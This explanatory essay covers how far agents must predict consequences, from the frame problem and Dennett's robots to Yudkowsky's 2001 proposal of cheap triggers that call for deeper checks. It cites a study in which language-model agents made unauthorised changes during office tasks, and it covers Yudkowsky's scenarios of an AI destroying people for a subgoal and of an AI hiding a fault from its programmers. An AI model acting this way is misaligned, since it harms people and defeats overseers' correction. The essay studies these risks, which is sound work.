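# How far ahead an agent must predict consequences, and whether cheap signals can tell it when to look further

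## Why can an agent not check every consequence of every action?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings, and a goal-directed agent chooses its actions for their expected results. Examples include a chess program, a delivery robot, software that books flights and answers email, and, much of the time, a person. An action has more consequences than any agent could trace, and tracing them takes time, so an agent must decide how far ahead to look and which actions to examine further. In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that an agent could use quick tests of an action's visible features to decide whether to look further.

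### How a goal-directed agent chooses

The agent starts from a model, meaning some description of how things stand and how actions change them. It lists the actions open to it, uses the model to predict what each would lead to, scores the predicted results and takes the action with the best score. Where the results are uncertain, the score is an average weighted by probability:

score(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

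Here a is an action, s is a state that might follow it, P(s | a) is the probability of s if the agent takes a, and V(s) is how good s is, given the agent's goals. Suppose a commuter values a dry bicycle ride at 10, a wet one at 2 and the bus at 7. With a 20 percent chance of rain, cycling has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which is higher than the bus's 7, so the commuter cycles.

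AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, rates a move in much this way, by estimating the quality of the positions likely to follow, as Rovatsos explains in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also increasingly plan by predicting the outcomes of their actions.

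Most of the difficulty comes from the Σ in the formula, which runs over every state that might follow. No real model covers them all. Rovatsos gives the example of a hotel safe with a four-digit code. A simple model includes whether the safe is locked and whether the guest has entered the right code, but omits whether there is any money inside. An agent that uses such a model to find the best action will ignore any side effect the designer left out. A side effect is a consequence that is not part of the action's goal. For example, someone opens a window to cool a room, and the cat gets out. The curtains moving and the street sounding louder are also side effects, though nobody minds them.

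### How fast the possible futures multiply

Suppose an agent has 10 options at each step and wants to plan 10 steps ahead. There are 100 possible sequences after two steps, 1,000 after three, and ten billion after ten. In general, b options at each of d steps give b^d sequences. A computer that examined a million sequences a second would get through the ten billion in just under three hours, which may be tolerable, but 20 steps would take it about three million years. A computer ten times as fast could plan only one step further in the same time.

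Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated how long a machine would take to check every possible continuation of a chess game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible sequences. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one sequence per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to calculate its first move; these figures actually give about 10^106 years. A designer could not store the best move for every position in advance either, because Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10^43.

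So every planner stops looking ahead at some point. An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, it models when it chooses an action. *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, contrasts a dog that turns and runs when its owner calls because a reward is coming soon with a person who works hard now for a holiday next year.

An agent can also give later rewards less weight instead of ignoring everything beyond a cutoff. It does this with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 per year treats $100 promised for next year as worth $90 today, and $100 promised for ten years from now as worth about $35.

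### Why the list of effects has no obvious end

Planning is easier in chess than in a kitchen, because the rules of chess state everything that a move can change and a kitchen has no such rules. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen, such as whether the kettle is on or the cupboard is shut, allow 2^30 combinations, more than a billion, and nobody could say that thirty facts were enough to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot must record the cup's new location. The room temperature and the teapot's location have not changed, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too.

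The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented an extreme example of how many facts a single action can change. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle in the universe that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Flicking the switch therefore changes a fact about every particle. Nobody cares about fridgeons, but an agent can call most of the world unchanged only after someone has decided which facts count.

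An agent can therefore save computation by limiting how widely it predicts consequences, as well as how far ahead. Yudkowsky's term "predictive horizon" means how much of an action's consequences, in time and in breadth, the agent computes before acting. A gardener felling a tree needs to think only a minute ahead but very widely, about the fence, the power line and the neighbour's car. A person choosing a savings account may think thirty years ahead about a single number.

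### Dennett's three robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) tells a story that has become the usual introduction to this problem. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the same wagon. R1 knew where the bomb was but did not work out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out too.

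The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. Faced with the same wagon, R1D1 proves that pulling it out will leave the colour of the walls unchanged. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. The designers find it sitting outside the room, doing nothing, and shout at it to act. It replies that it is ignoring thousands of implications it has judged irrelevant and adding each to a list, and the bomb explodes again.

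Dennett's robots suffer from the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who coined the term, used it for a narrower problem in logic. If a program is told only that painting a thing changes its colour and that moving a thing changes its place, it cannot deduce that a red chair is still red after someone has moved it. The designer has to add a rule for that, and for nearly every other pairing of an action with a property, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require almost 100,000 rules for things that don't change. Logicians later found ways to replace these rules with a general default that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence of change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow problem as more or less solved.

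The wider problem is how an agent can find the exceptions to the default without going through everything it knows. Better knowledge does not solve this problem. Dennett imagines an R1D1 with perfect probabilities for all the detectable effects of its actions: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to notice which of those probabilities matters. What is relevant also depends on the task, since one robot might take a cup from a cupboard to make tea and another to clear the shelf.

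Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". One reply is that people also have limited time, use rough shortcuts, and sometimes get it wrong, so a machine need do no better. Fodor answered that this justifies stopping somewhere but doesn't tell anyone where to stop. That seems right, and a test that takes little computation to identify which actions need a closer look is best read as a proposal about where to stop.

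Language models have made some progress on this problem. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave models a list of ten things going on in a city, from a broken-down car to mimosa in bloom, and asked which were relevant to the route to a library. Several commercial models scored consistently well. But the test is small, and the model is given all ten facts, whereas R1's difficulty was that nobody had written "the bomb will come too" on any list. Logicians call R1's difficulty the ramification problem: an action can have indirect effects that no description of it mentions. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, traced language models' mistakes in reasoning about actions to the frame and ramification problems, and to the related problem of listing everything an action needs in order to work. The models in both studies are now old.

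### Two ways to go wrong

R1 overlooked a harmful effect, while R1D1 spent its time on harmless ones. Correcting either fault tends to introduce the other. Sorting implications by relevance may not solve the problem, because R2D1 judged them one at a time and the sorting took as much work as it was meant to save.

Banks face a similar problem with card payments. A bank cannot phone its customers about every payment, so it might phone only about those above $1,000. The $1,000 rule is a trigger, a quick test that decides whether an action gets a deep check. The phone call is the deep check, an examination of an action's consequences that takes more time and effort, whether by simulation, reasoning or human review. If a thief spends $40, the rule doesn't catch it. This is a miss, a harmful action that a test lets through. The rule can also cause a false alarm, in which a test flags a harmless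 action, such as a customer buying an expensive sofa.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of proposed actions that are harmful, is 0.1 percent. If the rule catches 7 of the 10 frauds, its miss rate (the share of harmful actions let through) is 30 percent. If it also flags 999 of the 9,990 honest payments, its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions flagged) is 10 percent. Whether those rates are good depends on how much a fraud and a phone call cost.

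The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the loss from the time and effort that thinking takes. A shopper who has compared kettles for an hour, and might save another $3 by comparing them for a second hour, should probably buy one now. *Agent Design Space* plots an invented case in which a program's answer keeps improving while the penalty for delay grows. The best moment to act comes after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units the agent would have done better to act immediately on its first guess. An agent rarely knows how much another minute of thought would help, and working that out also takes time.

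### An early planner that checked for harm

Ten years after Dennett's story, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) tried to build the missing check into a planner. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of the paper's cases, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it has not backed up.

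Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two new kinds of instruction. "Dont-disturb" names a condition that, if true at the start, must stay true throughout the plan, even if the user orders otherwise. The weaker "restore" lets the plan make the condition false as long as it is true again at the end, as when a cook may dirty the pans but has to wash them. The user's orders take priority over "restore".

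Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each listed effect of the action with each "dont-disturb" condition. Suppose one condition is that no file may disappear unless a copy is on tape. If the planner considers deleting paper.tex, it finds a conflict. It could still go ahead if the effect already held at the start or if it could prevent the effect, but neither applies here. It must either copy the file to tape first or leave it undeleted.

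Each comparison is quick, because its time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the condition. With 6 effects and a condition of 5 terms, it takes about 30 small steps. The time for the whole search is harder to estimate. Refusing an action leaves fewer branches to explore, which can speed the planner up, but Weld and Etzioni found that it can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or keep it from ever halting. They rejected more thorough alternatives because of the computation required. Proving each action harmless before taking it was intractable, and scoring every outcome could, in the worst case, mean examining every plan.

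The quick comparison assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action's description lists all of its effects. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that this sidesteps the ramification problem. If the description of pulling R1's wagon mentioned only the battery, their planner would approve the plan. The check only looks up effects in a list, so whoever writes the list must already have worked out what those effects are.

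It also needs someone to name the forbidden changes in advance. Later researchers have tried to avoid this with an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. A landlord does something similar when a tenant leaves, checking the flat against the original inventory and charging for anything beyond the wear that would have happened anyway. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a version that penalizes the agent for making states of the world unreachable.

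The software agent of 1994 was hypothetical, but its successors now handle real email and still make R1's mistake. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 simulated office tasks and compared every change a model made with the changes the user had authorised. Models made an unauthorised change in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes were guesses at an unclear request, where the model should have asked. Without those tasks, the figure for successful runs falls to 4.1 percent. The study did not measure how much damage the unauthorised changes did.

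Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the target was linked to other items, such as a recurring series of meetings or a support ticket about the same customer (22.1 and 21.0 percent of runs, against 9.4 percent for isolated targets). For example, a user asks to move a review to 11 a.m., and the model also sends new invitations to outside partners. Predicting the outcome first does not always prevent this, because the prediction can be wrong. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* warns that an agent that trusts its own optimistic simulations may act when the conditions for the action are not met, and recommends checking with the environment or a stronger model first.

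## What did the original proposal say?

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in June 2001 through the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Friendly AI" means AI that makes plans in the real world and acts in ways that help people and do not harm them. Most of the document is about how to build a machine that has the right goals. The idea of tests that take little computation comes from a few pages on how such a machine can still make a stupid mistake.

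Yudkowsky has since called the document obsolete. Some readers in the forum thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* still valued it, and one knew of people at the institute who thought it made points found nowhere else. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the part of the theory that describes the machine's objective, which is separate from how the machine catches its mistakes.

### The full calculation and the shortcut

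Yudkowsky started from the ideal way to choose an action, the same probability-weighted average that the commuter used to choose between the bicycle and the bus. The value of each outcome is a sum over the agent's top-level goals:

V(s) = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ(s)

Here fᵢ(s) is how fully state s meets goal i, and the weight wᵢ is how much that goal matters. A negative weight marks something to avoid.

Suppose a removal robot gains 10 points for clearing a flat and loses 10,000 if it hurts someone. Dropping the refrigerator out of an upstairs window clears the flat at once, but there is a 1 percent chance that someone is standing below, so the expected value is 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90. Carrying the refrigerator downstairs is slower and scores only 8, but it is the better choice. If the robot stops predicting when the refrigerator leaves the window, it ignores the possible injury and rates dropping at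 10, above carrying at 8.

No real machine can compute the whole sum, so Yudkowsky's design approximates it. The agent breaks its plan into smaller goals and treats each one as a question that needs only nearby facts. It also treats thinking further as an action like any other, worth taking if it is likely to speed things up or prevent an error. Yudkowsky gave no method for estimating that likelihood.

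### The refrigerator and the bottle of Coke

To recognise a mistake before making it, an agent needs knowledge, enough ability to predict consequences, and some sense of which actions need checking. The robot may know that heavy objects fall and that falling objects injure people, and it may have enough computing power to combine those facts. But if it assumes that "drop the refrigerator" needs as little checking as "open a bottle of Coke", it will predict only a very short way ahead and never use that knowledge.

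People rarely make this mistake. Someone about to push a refrigerator out of a window first looks down to check whether anyone is in danger, but people don't do that before opening a Coke. To know they should look, they only need to notice that the object is heavy and is going out of a window. Yudkowsky called such things local features of an action, because a person can perceive them without predicting anything. A machine might use quantities, for example by noticing that an action affects a gigabyte of memory or a hundred-kilogram object.

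No experiment supports this observation about people, and the example is a favourable one because everybody has known since childhood that heavy things fall. People are worse at anticipating less familiar dangers, such as accidentally replying to an entire mailing list.

### Four layers of checking

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* lists four layers of mistake detection, and the removal robot can illustrate each of them.

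The first layer checks for local problems, such as a doorway too narrow for the refrigerator, while the robot is still making plans. These checks have to be quick because the robot may consider a great many possible steps.

The second layer is a check of the finished plan. Yudkowsky thought it sensible to retrace the reasons for an action up to the top-level goal if this took little computation, because a reason can stop applying while the agent is busy. For example, if the owner has decided to keep the refrigerator, the robot should find that out before it starts lifting.

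The third layer is the trigger, which sets how far ahead the agent must predict based on whether the action might have large, irreversible consequences. Yudkowsky described this test as a kind of perception. The robot registers the weight and the window before it considers who is on the pavement.

In the fourth layer, the deep check, the robot predicts the consequences and judges whether they are bad. It looks at the pavement, works out where the refrigerator will land and finds the pedestrian.

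The trigger and the deep check both run on the finished plan, so the layers overlap somewhat. The order matters because a false alarm from the trigger wastes only one deep check, while a miss means the deep check never runs, however good it is.

### Why the deep check waits until the end

Yudkowsky proposed suggesting plans with local rules that take little computing, then verifying the chosen plan with one global check before acting. Suppose the robot considers 100 candidate plans. The local rules use 1 unit of computing per plan, the trigger uses 1 unit, and a deep check uses 1,000.

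| Method | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| Deep check on every candidate | 100 + 100 × 1,000 = 100,100 |
| Deep check on the finished plan only | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Trigger on the finished plan, which calls for a deep check one time in 20 | 100 + 1 + 50 = 151 on average |

Moving the deep check to the end reduces the computation by a factor of about 90, and the trigger reduces it by another factor of seven. The saving shrinks if the deep check rejects plans. If the robot's three highest-ranked plans fail and the fourth passes, and all four set off the trigger, the total is 100 + 4 × 1,001 = 4,104 units, which is still about a twenty-fourth of the computation needed to run the deep check on every plan.

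The arrangement depends on plans being easier to judge than to invent. Yudkowsky held that an AI must be able to understand something before it can invent it. Most people could not design a bicycle from scratch, but they can see that one with square wheels won't work. An agent can therefore apply broad knowledge to a single finished plan, even if using all that knowledge at every step of the search would be impractical.

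### Grams and the Riemann hypothesis

The rule about grams appears in a far more extreme example, which Yudkowsky remembered hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. More computing power would improve the AI's chances, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone.

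Yudkowsky called this kind of error a "subgoal stomp", in which a step towards a goal wrecks the goal. The AI was seeking the proof only because people had asked for it, and nobody was left to receive it. He compared this to putting on your shoes before your socks.

It could happen because the AI gives the conversion too short a predictive horizon to foresee the effects on people. Yudkowsky answered that "just checking the amount of matter, in grams" would be enough to make the AI devote a lot of computation to predicting the consequences. The solar system has a mass of about 2 × 10^33 grams and a refrigerator about 10^5, so any plausible threshold would catch this plan. This easy case doesn't show whether mass is a good guide to harm among ordinary actions.

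The AI uses the weight only to decide whether to look further. A loaded cargo ship leaving port would set off the same trigger, and the AI would let it sail after the deep check.

The same disaster could happen if someone made proving the hypothesis the AI's only top-level goal. The trigger would work perfectly, but the AI would examine the consequences at length and find nothing wrong with them, because it would give no weight to human lives. Yudkowsky thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead anyone to build such a machine, but the example shows that a trigger can protect people only if the agent already cares about what the deep check will find.

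The hypothesis is no longer open. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. The proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code.

### Injunctions

Yudkowsky proposed injunctions for cases where a deep check takes too many resources or the agent can't do it properly. An injunction is a rule that the agent follows without recomputing the reasons for it, even when its own reading of the situation favors breaking the rule.

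His example is the habit of leaving early for the airport. Suppose leaving 30 minutes early removes a 10 percent chance of missing the flight, and a missed flight wastes 600 minutes. The habit is good even though it wastes half an hour on nine trips out of ten, because it takes 30 minutes per trip and saves an average of 60.

People need such rules partly because they reason badly under temptation. A traveller who recalculates the safety margin while trying to finish one more email will probably miss the plane. Yudkowsky believed that an AI would not have this weakness and could often rerun the reasoning behind a rule. It would still need injunctions where the consequences are too numerous or tangled to compute, where local details hardly affect the answer, or where an action is too quick and automatic to get any thought. Programmers might also give an injunction to an AI too immature to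 predict a certain harm, or to see why it is a harm. Ruling out some actions can also leave a planner with less to search, as Weld and Etzioni had found with their forbidden changes.

A rule that guards against rare disasters almost never produces a visible benefit, so an AI that learns from experience might discard it. Yudkowsky worked through the arithmetic for curiosity, which also rarely brings a benefit, and noted that injunctions have a similar structure. Suppose programmers tell an AI, with 98 percent confidence, that a habit helps once in every thousand tries. Each failure is slight evidence against their claim, and the AI lowers its confidence using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. Its confidence is still 90 percent after 1,694 failures and falls to 10 percent only after 6,086. Even then the habit may be worth keeping. If the rare benefit is avoiding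 a loss of $1 million, the habit is worth 0.1 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $100 each time the AI follows it.

An injunction against dropping heavy objects from windows would have saved the pedestrian without the robot having to predict anything. It would also stop the robot from throwing a mattress into an empty, fenced-off yard, whereas a trigger would only have made it look first. Stating the injunction more forcefully would not help. Yudkowsky argued that an unconditional promise has a special psychological hold on a person, but making a machine's injunction unconditional only removes its exceptions.

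### What Yudkowsky doubted

Yudkowsky was not sure that a machine could recognise danger as easily as a person can. A human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each able to fire about 200 times a second, which gives 2 × 10^16 firings per second. Much of this machinery only recognises things. Yudkowsky compared it with a computer of 32 processors running at 2 gigahertz, which performs 6.4 × 10^10 cycles per second, about 300,000 times fewer. The ratio is only a rough guide because a synapse firing and a processor cycle are not equivalent. Still, Yudkowsky thought such a machine could easily be worse than people at spotting dangerous actions "by multiple orders of magnitude".

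One possible remedy was to let the machine improve its own triggers. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, consisted largely of rules of thumb that could rewrite other rules of thumb, including the ones that did the rewriting. Yudkowsky thought this method could probably produce good rules for spotting danger, but added that he might be wrong. Neural networks have since let machines do many kinds of recognition with little computation, which weakens the hardware comparison somewhat, but it is a separate question whether they can recognise dangerous actions.

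Yudkowsky also warned that a late check only partly makes up for a plan made without the concern in mind. For example, if nothing in the removal robot's search favours the safety of passers-by, all 100 of its candidate plans may involve getting a refrigerator out of a window. The deep check can use about 100,000 units to reject them all, and the robot will still have no safe plan. If the deep check is also flawed, the robot may act on a dangerous plan that gets past it. He added that a large effect split into many small actions might escape a test of quantity.

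For these reasons he called the late check an interim solution, to use until an AI has good general judgement. He distrusted rules that programmers add to fix particular problems, because they can make a system look more capable than it is. A solution that the AI works out itself can improve as the AI does, unlike a fixed threshold of 50 kilograms.

### Why he was optimistic anyway

Despite these doubts, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* ranks innocent mistakes among the least frightening ways for an AI to fail. One reason is that the AI can notice the bad result, trace its cause and change itself to avoid repeating that kind of mistake. This assumes that the damage is survivable and that the AI still has the right goals afterwards. Even then, learning from the mistake does not undo the harm to the pedestrian in the refrigerator example.

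Yudkowsky also expected mistakes to become rarer as intelligence grows. An AI needs intelligence to do serious damage, so by the time it could dismantle the solar system, it should be intelligent enough to notice that people live there. This is plausible for an AI that gained all its power through its own intelligence, but less convincing for software that gets its power from its owners, who can give even a mediocre program access to their files and bank accounts in a few minutes. The language models that made unauthorised changes during simulated office work were using power given to them in this way.

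He did consider an AI with more power than judgement. He wrote that it should avoid potentially dangerous actions and wait for better software or hardware, for years if necessary. Unlike people, it would not have to take risks just to keep up with rivals. But an agent can only avoid potentially dangerous actions if it can recognise them, and it relies on the trigger for that, so this fallback fails whenever the trigger does.

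Yudkowsky's last reason was that small errors should come before large ones. He expected programmers to see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one made the AI act against people's interests, and several dozen obvious catastrophic failures before one went unnoticed. A laboratory that had never seen an innocent mistake cause a catastrophe could therefore be fairly confident that none had done so unnoticed.

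If harmless mistakes outnumbered serious ones by a hundred to one and they arrived in random order, the chance that a serious one came first would be 1 in 101. This assumes that both kinds come from the same pool. An AI that only edits files in a laboratory will make many mistakes with files but none moving refrigerators, so its record is little help in predicting how it would behave in a removal firm. Some accidents, such as the escape of a machine that copies itself, also have no small version.

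Yudkowsky described how the reassurances could all fail together. In his scenario, a young AI that can modify itself makes an innocent error that wipes out its goals, and nobody notices. The effects appear before the AI can find the fault in its own code, but after it has become able to hide the fault from its programmers. To prevent this, he suggested making the goals harder to damage with a single error and improving the detection of errors as they occur.

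The same document advises designers not to rely on the optimistic case. The builder of a toll bridge should plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. AI designers should likewise assume that the first version must make no errors from which it cannot recover. By 2022 this assumption had become Yudkowsky's main expectation. His *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) grants that people could make advanced AI safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but argues that they will have only a "first critical try". On this view, some of the worst problems appear only in systems already capable enough to be dangerous, so a record of only small mistakes would give no warning of them.

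## How far ahead does a planner need to look?

Yudkowsky wanted an agent to look further ahead for some actions than for others. A simpler design gives the agent one fixed planning horizon, long enough that consequences beyond it hardly matter. Whether such a horizon exists depends mostly on how heavily the agent weights later rewards.

### The discounting bound

Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and R at every step, without end, and has a discount factor of g. It considers only the next H steps and takes the plan that scores best over them. Any other plan can then be better only because of what happens after step H. Those later rewards are worth at most

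g^H R + g^(H+1) R + g^(H+2) R + … = g^H R / (1 − g)

This holds because, if L is the sum, gL is the same sum without its first term. So L − gL = g^H R, and dividing by 1 − g gives the result.

With g = 0.99 and R = 1, the agent can collect at most 1 / 0.01 = 100 in total. If its designer will accept a loss of 1, then 0.99^H / 0.01 must be no more than 1. That requires H to be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, or about 458.2, so the agent must plan 459 steps ahead. The answer changes quickly with the discount factor:

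| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Steps needed to lose at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 |

These figures apply to a single choice of plan. An agent that replans at every step can lose this much at every decision, which weakens the guarantee by another factor of 1/(1 − g). With a discount factor of 0.99, it would need to look 917 steps ahead to get the same guarantee.

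With 10 options per step, 459 steps allow 10^459 sequences, too many for any agent to try. Most planners stop much earlier and estimate how good the situation is at that point. If the estimate is off by at most E, the loss from stopping after H steps is at most 2g^H E. An agent whose estimates are always within 5 points of the truth would need 230 steps instead of 459. That is still too many for an exhaustive search, but better estimates allow a shorter search.

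The bound also depends on how bad a single step can be. The removal robot loses 10,000 points if it injures someone. If that could happen at any step, and the other rewards lie between 0 and 1, the horizon grows from 459 steps to 1,375.

A discount factor describes what the agent cares about, and tells us nothing about when harm will happen. Suppose an agent decides once a minute and has a discount factor of 0.99. It treats a 10,000-point injury at this time tomorrow as a loss of about 0.005 points, because 0.99^1440 is about half a millionth. The agent can safely ignore tomorrow by its own scoring, but the person it injures cannot. (Whether harm in the far future should count for less is a moral question, and the bound takes the answer as given.)

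### Planning without discounting

With a discount factor of 1, a reward a million steps away counts as much as an immediate one, and the formula divides by zero. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that an agent with an infinite planning horizon generally needs a discount factor below 1 for its expected score to be well defined. The total reward is finite in a task with a fixed end, but an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead can miss most of it.

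Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, proved this by inventing a task made of a series of forks. At each fork the agent chooses between two roads. Neither pays anything for k steps, and then at step k + 1 one road pays R and the other pays nothing. Both roads lead to the next fork. An agent that looks k steps ahead can't tell the roads apart, and by the time the reward comes into range it has already chosen. If it always picks the wrong road, then over a task of T steps it loses

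R × (T − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down

If the task lasts 1,000 steps and R is 1, an agent that looks 9 steps ahead loses 99 points, one that looks 19 steps ahead loses 49, and one that looks 99 steps ahead loses 9. Doubling the lookahead roughly halves the loss. But if the agent had 10 options at each step, going from 9 steps to 19 would multiply the number of possible action sequences by ten billion.

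This is a worst case, since every reward lies exactly one step out of range and the agent breaks every tie the wrong way. Real tasks may be less demanding. *AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot that pours water into cups and sometimes has to recheck which cup is least full. Across 4,600 simulated episodes, losses did not differ significantly between planning one step ahead and two.

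Some decisions also need lookahead more than others. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old language model, questions that required following several links through a database of facts. When the model simply took the most promising link each time, it often went wrong at the first step and rarely recovered. Looking ahead helped a lot, but when the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods with and without lookahead did equally well. When they forced a misleading first step, all the methods failed. In this test, nearly all the benefit of looking ahead came from the first decision, which gives some support for spending computation selectively.

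### When nothing further ahead can change the decision

Suppose a driver is low on petrol and knows that it is expensive here but cheap at a station 50 kilometres down the road. The driver should buy just enough to reach that station, whatever petrol costs further on, so looking up prices 500 kilometres away would be a waste of time, even if the driver cares about all future spending.

In operations research, the mathematical study of scheduling and logistics, a forecast horizon is a planning horizon so long that no information from beyond it can change the present decision. *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) studies forecast horizons for batteries whose operators buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The operator plans over many periods, carries out only the beginning of the plan, and then plans again.

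In one of the paper's illustrations, the operator must commit to a schedule for the first 24 periods. Two price series agree for 36 periods and then diverge, and their best schedules for the first 24 periods differ, so knowing 36 periods of prices is not enough. In another case, two series agree for 48 periods and their best schedules for the first 24 are the same. This suggests that 48 periods may be enough but doesn't prove it, because a third series with the same first 48 prices might require a different schedule.

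Prat and colleagues found an exact test that requires solving the problem only twice, rather than trying every possible future. The operator finds the best schedule that leaves the battery as empty as possible after 48 periods, and the best one that leaves it as full as possible. If both can have the same charge at the end of period 24, looking 48 periods ahead is enough. This works because later prices can affect the early decisions only by changing how much charge is worth having at the end of period 48, and the two schedules cover the extremes.

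Prat and colleagues also showed that a forecast horizon does not always exist. For example, suppose a battery holds its charge indefinitely but loses a fifth of the energy each time someone charges and discharges it. Electricity sells for 10 cents a unit today and 9.9 cents on every later day in the forecast. If the price never rises, the owner should sell today. If it will jump to 20 cents in some later year, the owner should keep the charge, because replacing each unit sold would require buying 1.25 units for about 12.4 cents. However long the forecast is, the owner can't tell which case applies if it shows only more days at 9.9 cents.

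The test shows when an agent can stop looking further ahead without losing anything. It is practical for batteries because only a battery's charge carries over from one period to the next, and that charge lies between empty and full. Defining the two extremes would be much harder for everything that might follow from dropping a refrigerator out of a window.

### Why looking further can make a plan worse

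So far we have assumed that the agent predicts correctly as far ahead as it looks. If its model is inaccurate, a longer plan can be worse as well as slower, because errors build up along it. Someone who thinks each city block is 10 metres longer than it is will be 20 metres out after two blocks and 500 metres out after fifty.

Jiang and colleagues (2015) showed that an agent with little data should plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that measures its real success. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate the result. Let G be the discount factor that measures success and g the one the agent plans with, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. With high probability,

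loss ≤ (G − g) / ((1 − G)(1 − g)) + 2ge / (1 − g)²

The first term is the loss from not looking far enough ahead, and it disappears when g equals G. The second is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, and it rises steeply as g approaches 1. The model's error, e, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

If G is 0.99, the agent can lose at most 100 points. With e at 0.01, planning with g = 0.99 gives a bound of 198, which guarantees nothing. Planning with g = 0.9 gives 90 + 1.8 = 91.8, which is a weak guarantee but better than none. With 100 times as much data, e would fall to about 0.001, and the bound would be 19.8 for g = 0.99 and 90.2 for g = 0.9, so planning further ahead would have a much lower bound. These are upper limits, and real losses can be much smaller, but Khetarpal and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small simulated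 problem with 10 states and 2 actions. As the number of samples rose from 5 to 50, it became worth planning further ahead.

The same pattern appears in battery scheduling. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) distinguish a sufficient horizon, beyond which more information makes no difference, from an optimal horizon, beyond which it makes the schedule worse. With perfect forecasts there is only a sufficient horizon. When they added forecast errors to artificial price data, the optimal horizon became shorter for every type of battery, and real market data showed broadly similar trends. Forecast errors matter less for a battery that charges and discharges quickly, because it has usually acted before the forecast goes wrong.

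Learned simulators have this problem too. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action, and a planner can use it to try out plans without acting. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a world model for controlling simulated machines, with a planner that normally looks 6 steps ahead. The researchers then varied the horizon without retraining the model:

| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best score (horizon) | Score at 20 steps | Planning time at 20 steps, relative to 6 |
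|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 | 4.6 times |
| Make a two-legged cheetah run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 | 3.3 times |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 | 3.2 times |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 | 3.3 times |

Looking 20 steps ahead took three to five times as long and gave a worse score on three of the four tasks. On the finger task, the score fell by 86 percent, and the model's prediction error rose from 0.72 after 3 steps to 11.55 after 20. Prediction error may not fully explain the lower scores, because the planner tried the same number of candidate plans at every horizon and so searched the longer plans less thoroughly.

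### The horizon effect in chess

A chess program has a perfect model of the game, because the rules determine exactly what each move does. The hard part is estimating how good a position is where the search stops. A simple program might search a few moves ahead and then add up the values of the pieces, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9.

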